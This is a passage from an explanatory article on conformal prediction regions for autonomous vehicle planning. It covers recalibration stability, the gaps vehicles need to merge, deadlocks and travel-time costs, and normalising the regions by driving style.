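Repeated calibration settles if each correction causes a smaller one. If widening the region by 1 metre changes the next calibrated radius by half a metre, the corrections shrink to 0.5 metres, 0.25 metres and so on. If each correction causes a larger one, the process may never settle. In the three-vehicle test, a version that recalibrated without retraining the forecaster became unstable when Binny and Dixit ran it for longer.

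In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim for a guarantee at every round, including those before the process settles. They assume a limit on how strongly other road users can react and add a margin for that reaction before changing the vehicle's plan. If changing the planned acceleration by 1 metre per second squared can move another road user by at most 2 metres, a change of 0.5 requires 1 metre of extra margin.

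This limit may be hard to justify for human drivers. A driver waiting at a side road either pulls out or stays, and a slight change in the approaching vehicle's speed can reverse that decision. A limit large enough to cover both outcomes could make the region too wide to be useful.

### The cost of wider regions

To pull in between two cars, a 5-metre vehicle needs a gap of 5 metres plus one radius at each end. In the example, the gap is 11 metres with the unrepaired radius, 14 metres with the correct radius and 32 metres with the robust radius based on the driver mix. In dense traffic, a vehicle that requires a 32-metre gap may never merge.

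Circular prediction regions also suit vehicles poorly. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide and cars are 1.8 metres wide, two cars side by side have 1.7 metres between them, so a circle with a radius larger than that blocks the next lane. Differences in speed and acceleration mainly cause errors along the road, so a long, narrow region could cover them while blocking less of the next lane.

In Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle test, the single calibration increased average travel time by 25 percent compared with no regions. It also led to deadlocks, in which the vehicle never reached its goal. The average includes only successful trips, so the true delay is larger.

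Huang, Sharma and colleagues measured a similar drawback in a simulated motorway with 50 other cars. Their vehicle switched from a fast driving policy to a safe one whenever a conformal bound indicated that another car might come too close. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds.

| Permitted speed | Fast policy | Switching policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m/s, as in training | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
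| 20–40 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |

At the unfamiliar speeds, switching nearly doubled the length of a run but slowed the vehicle by 32 percent. The shift here is in the vehicle's own speed, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much caution around aggressive drivers would slow a vehicle.

Recognising driving style could let the planner leave less room around cautious drivers. Lindemann and colleagues describe a version of conformal prediction that divides each error by the typical error estimated for that input. If the forecaster could identify style perfectly in the worked example, cautious drivers would get a radius of 2.3 metres and aggressive drivers 5.7 metres. Coverage would be 90 percent for each style and therefore for any mix of the two. If a few seconds of driving do not reveal the style, the planner has to leave the same room around every car.
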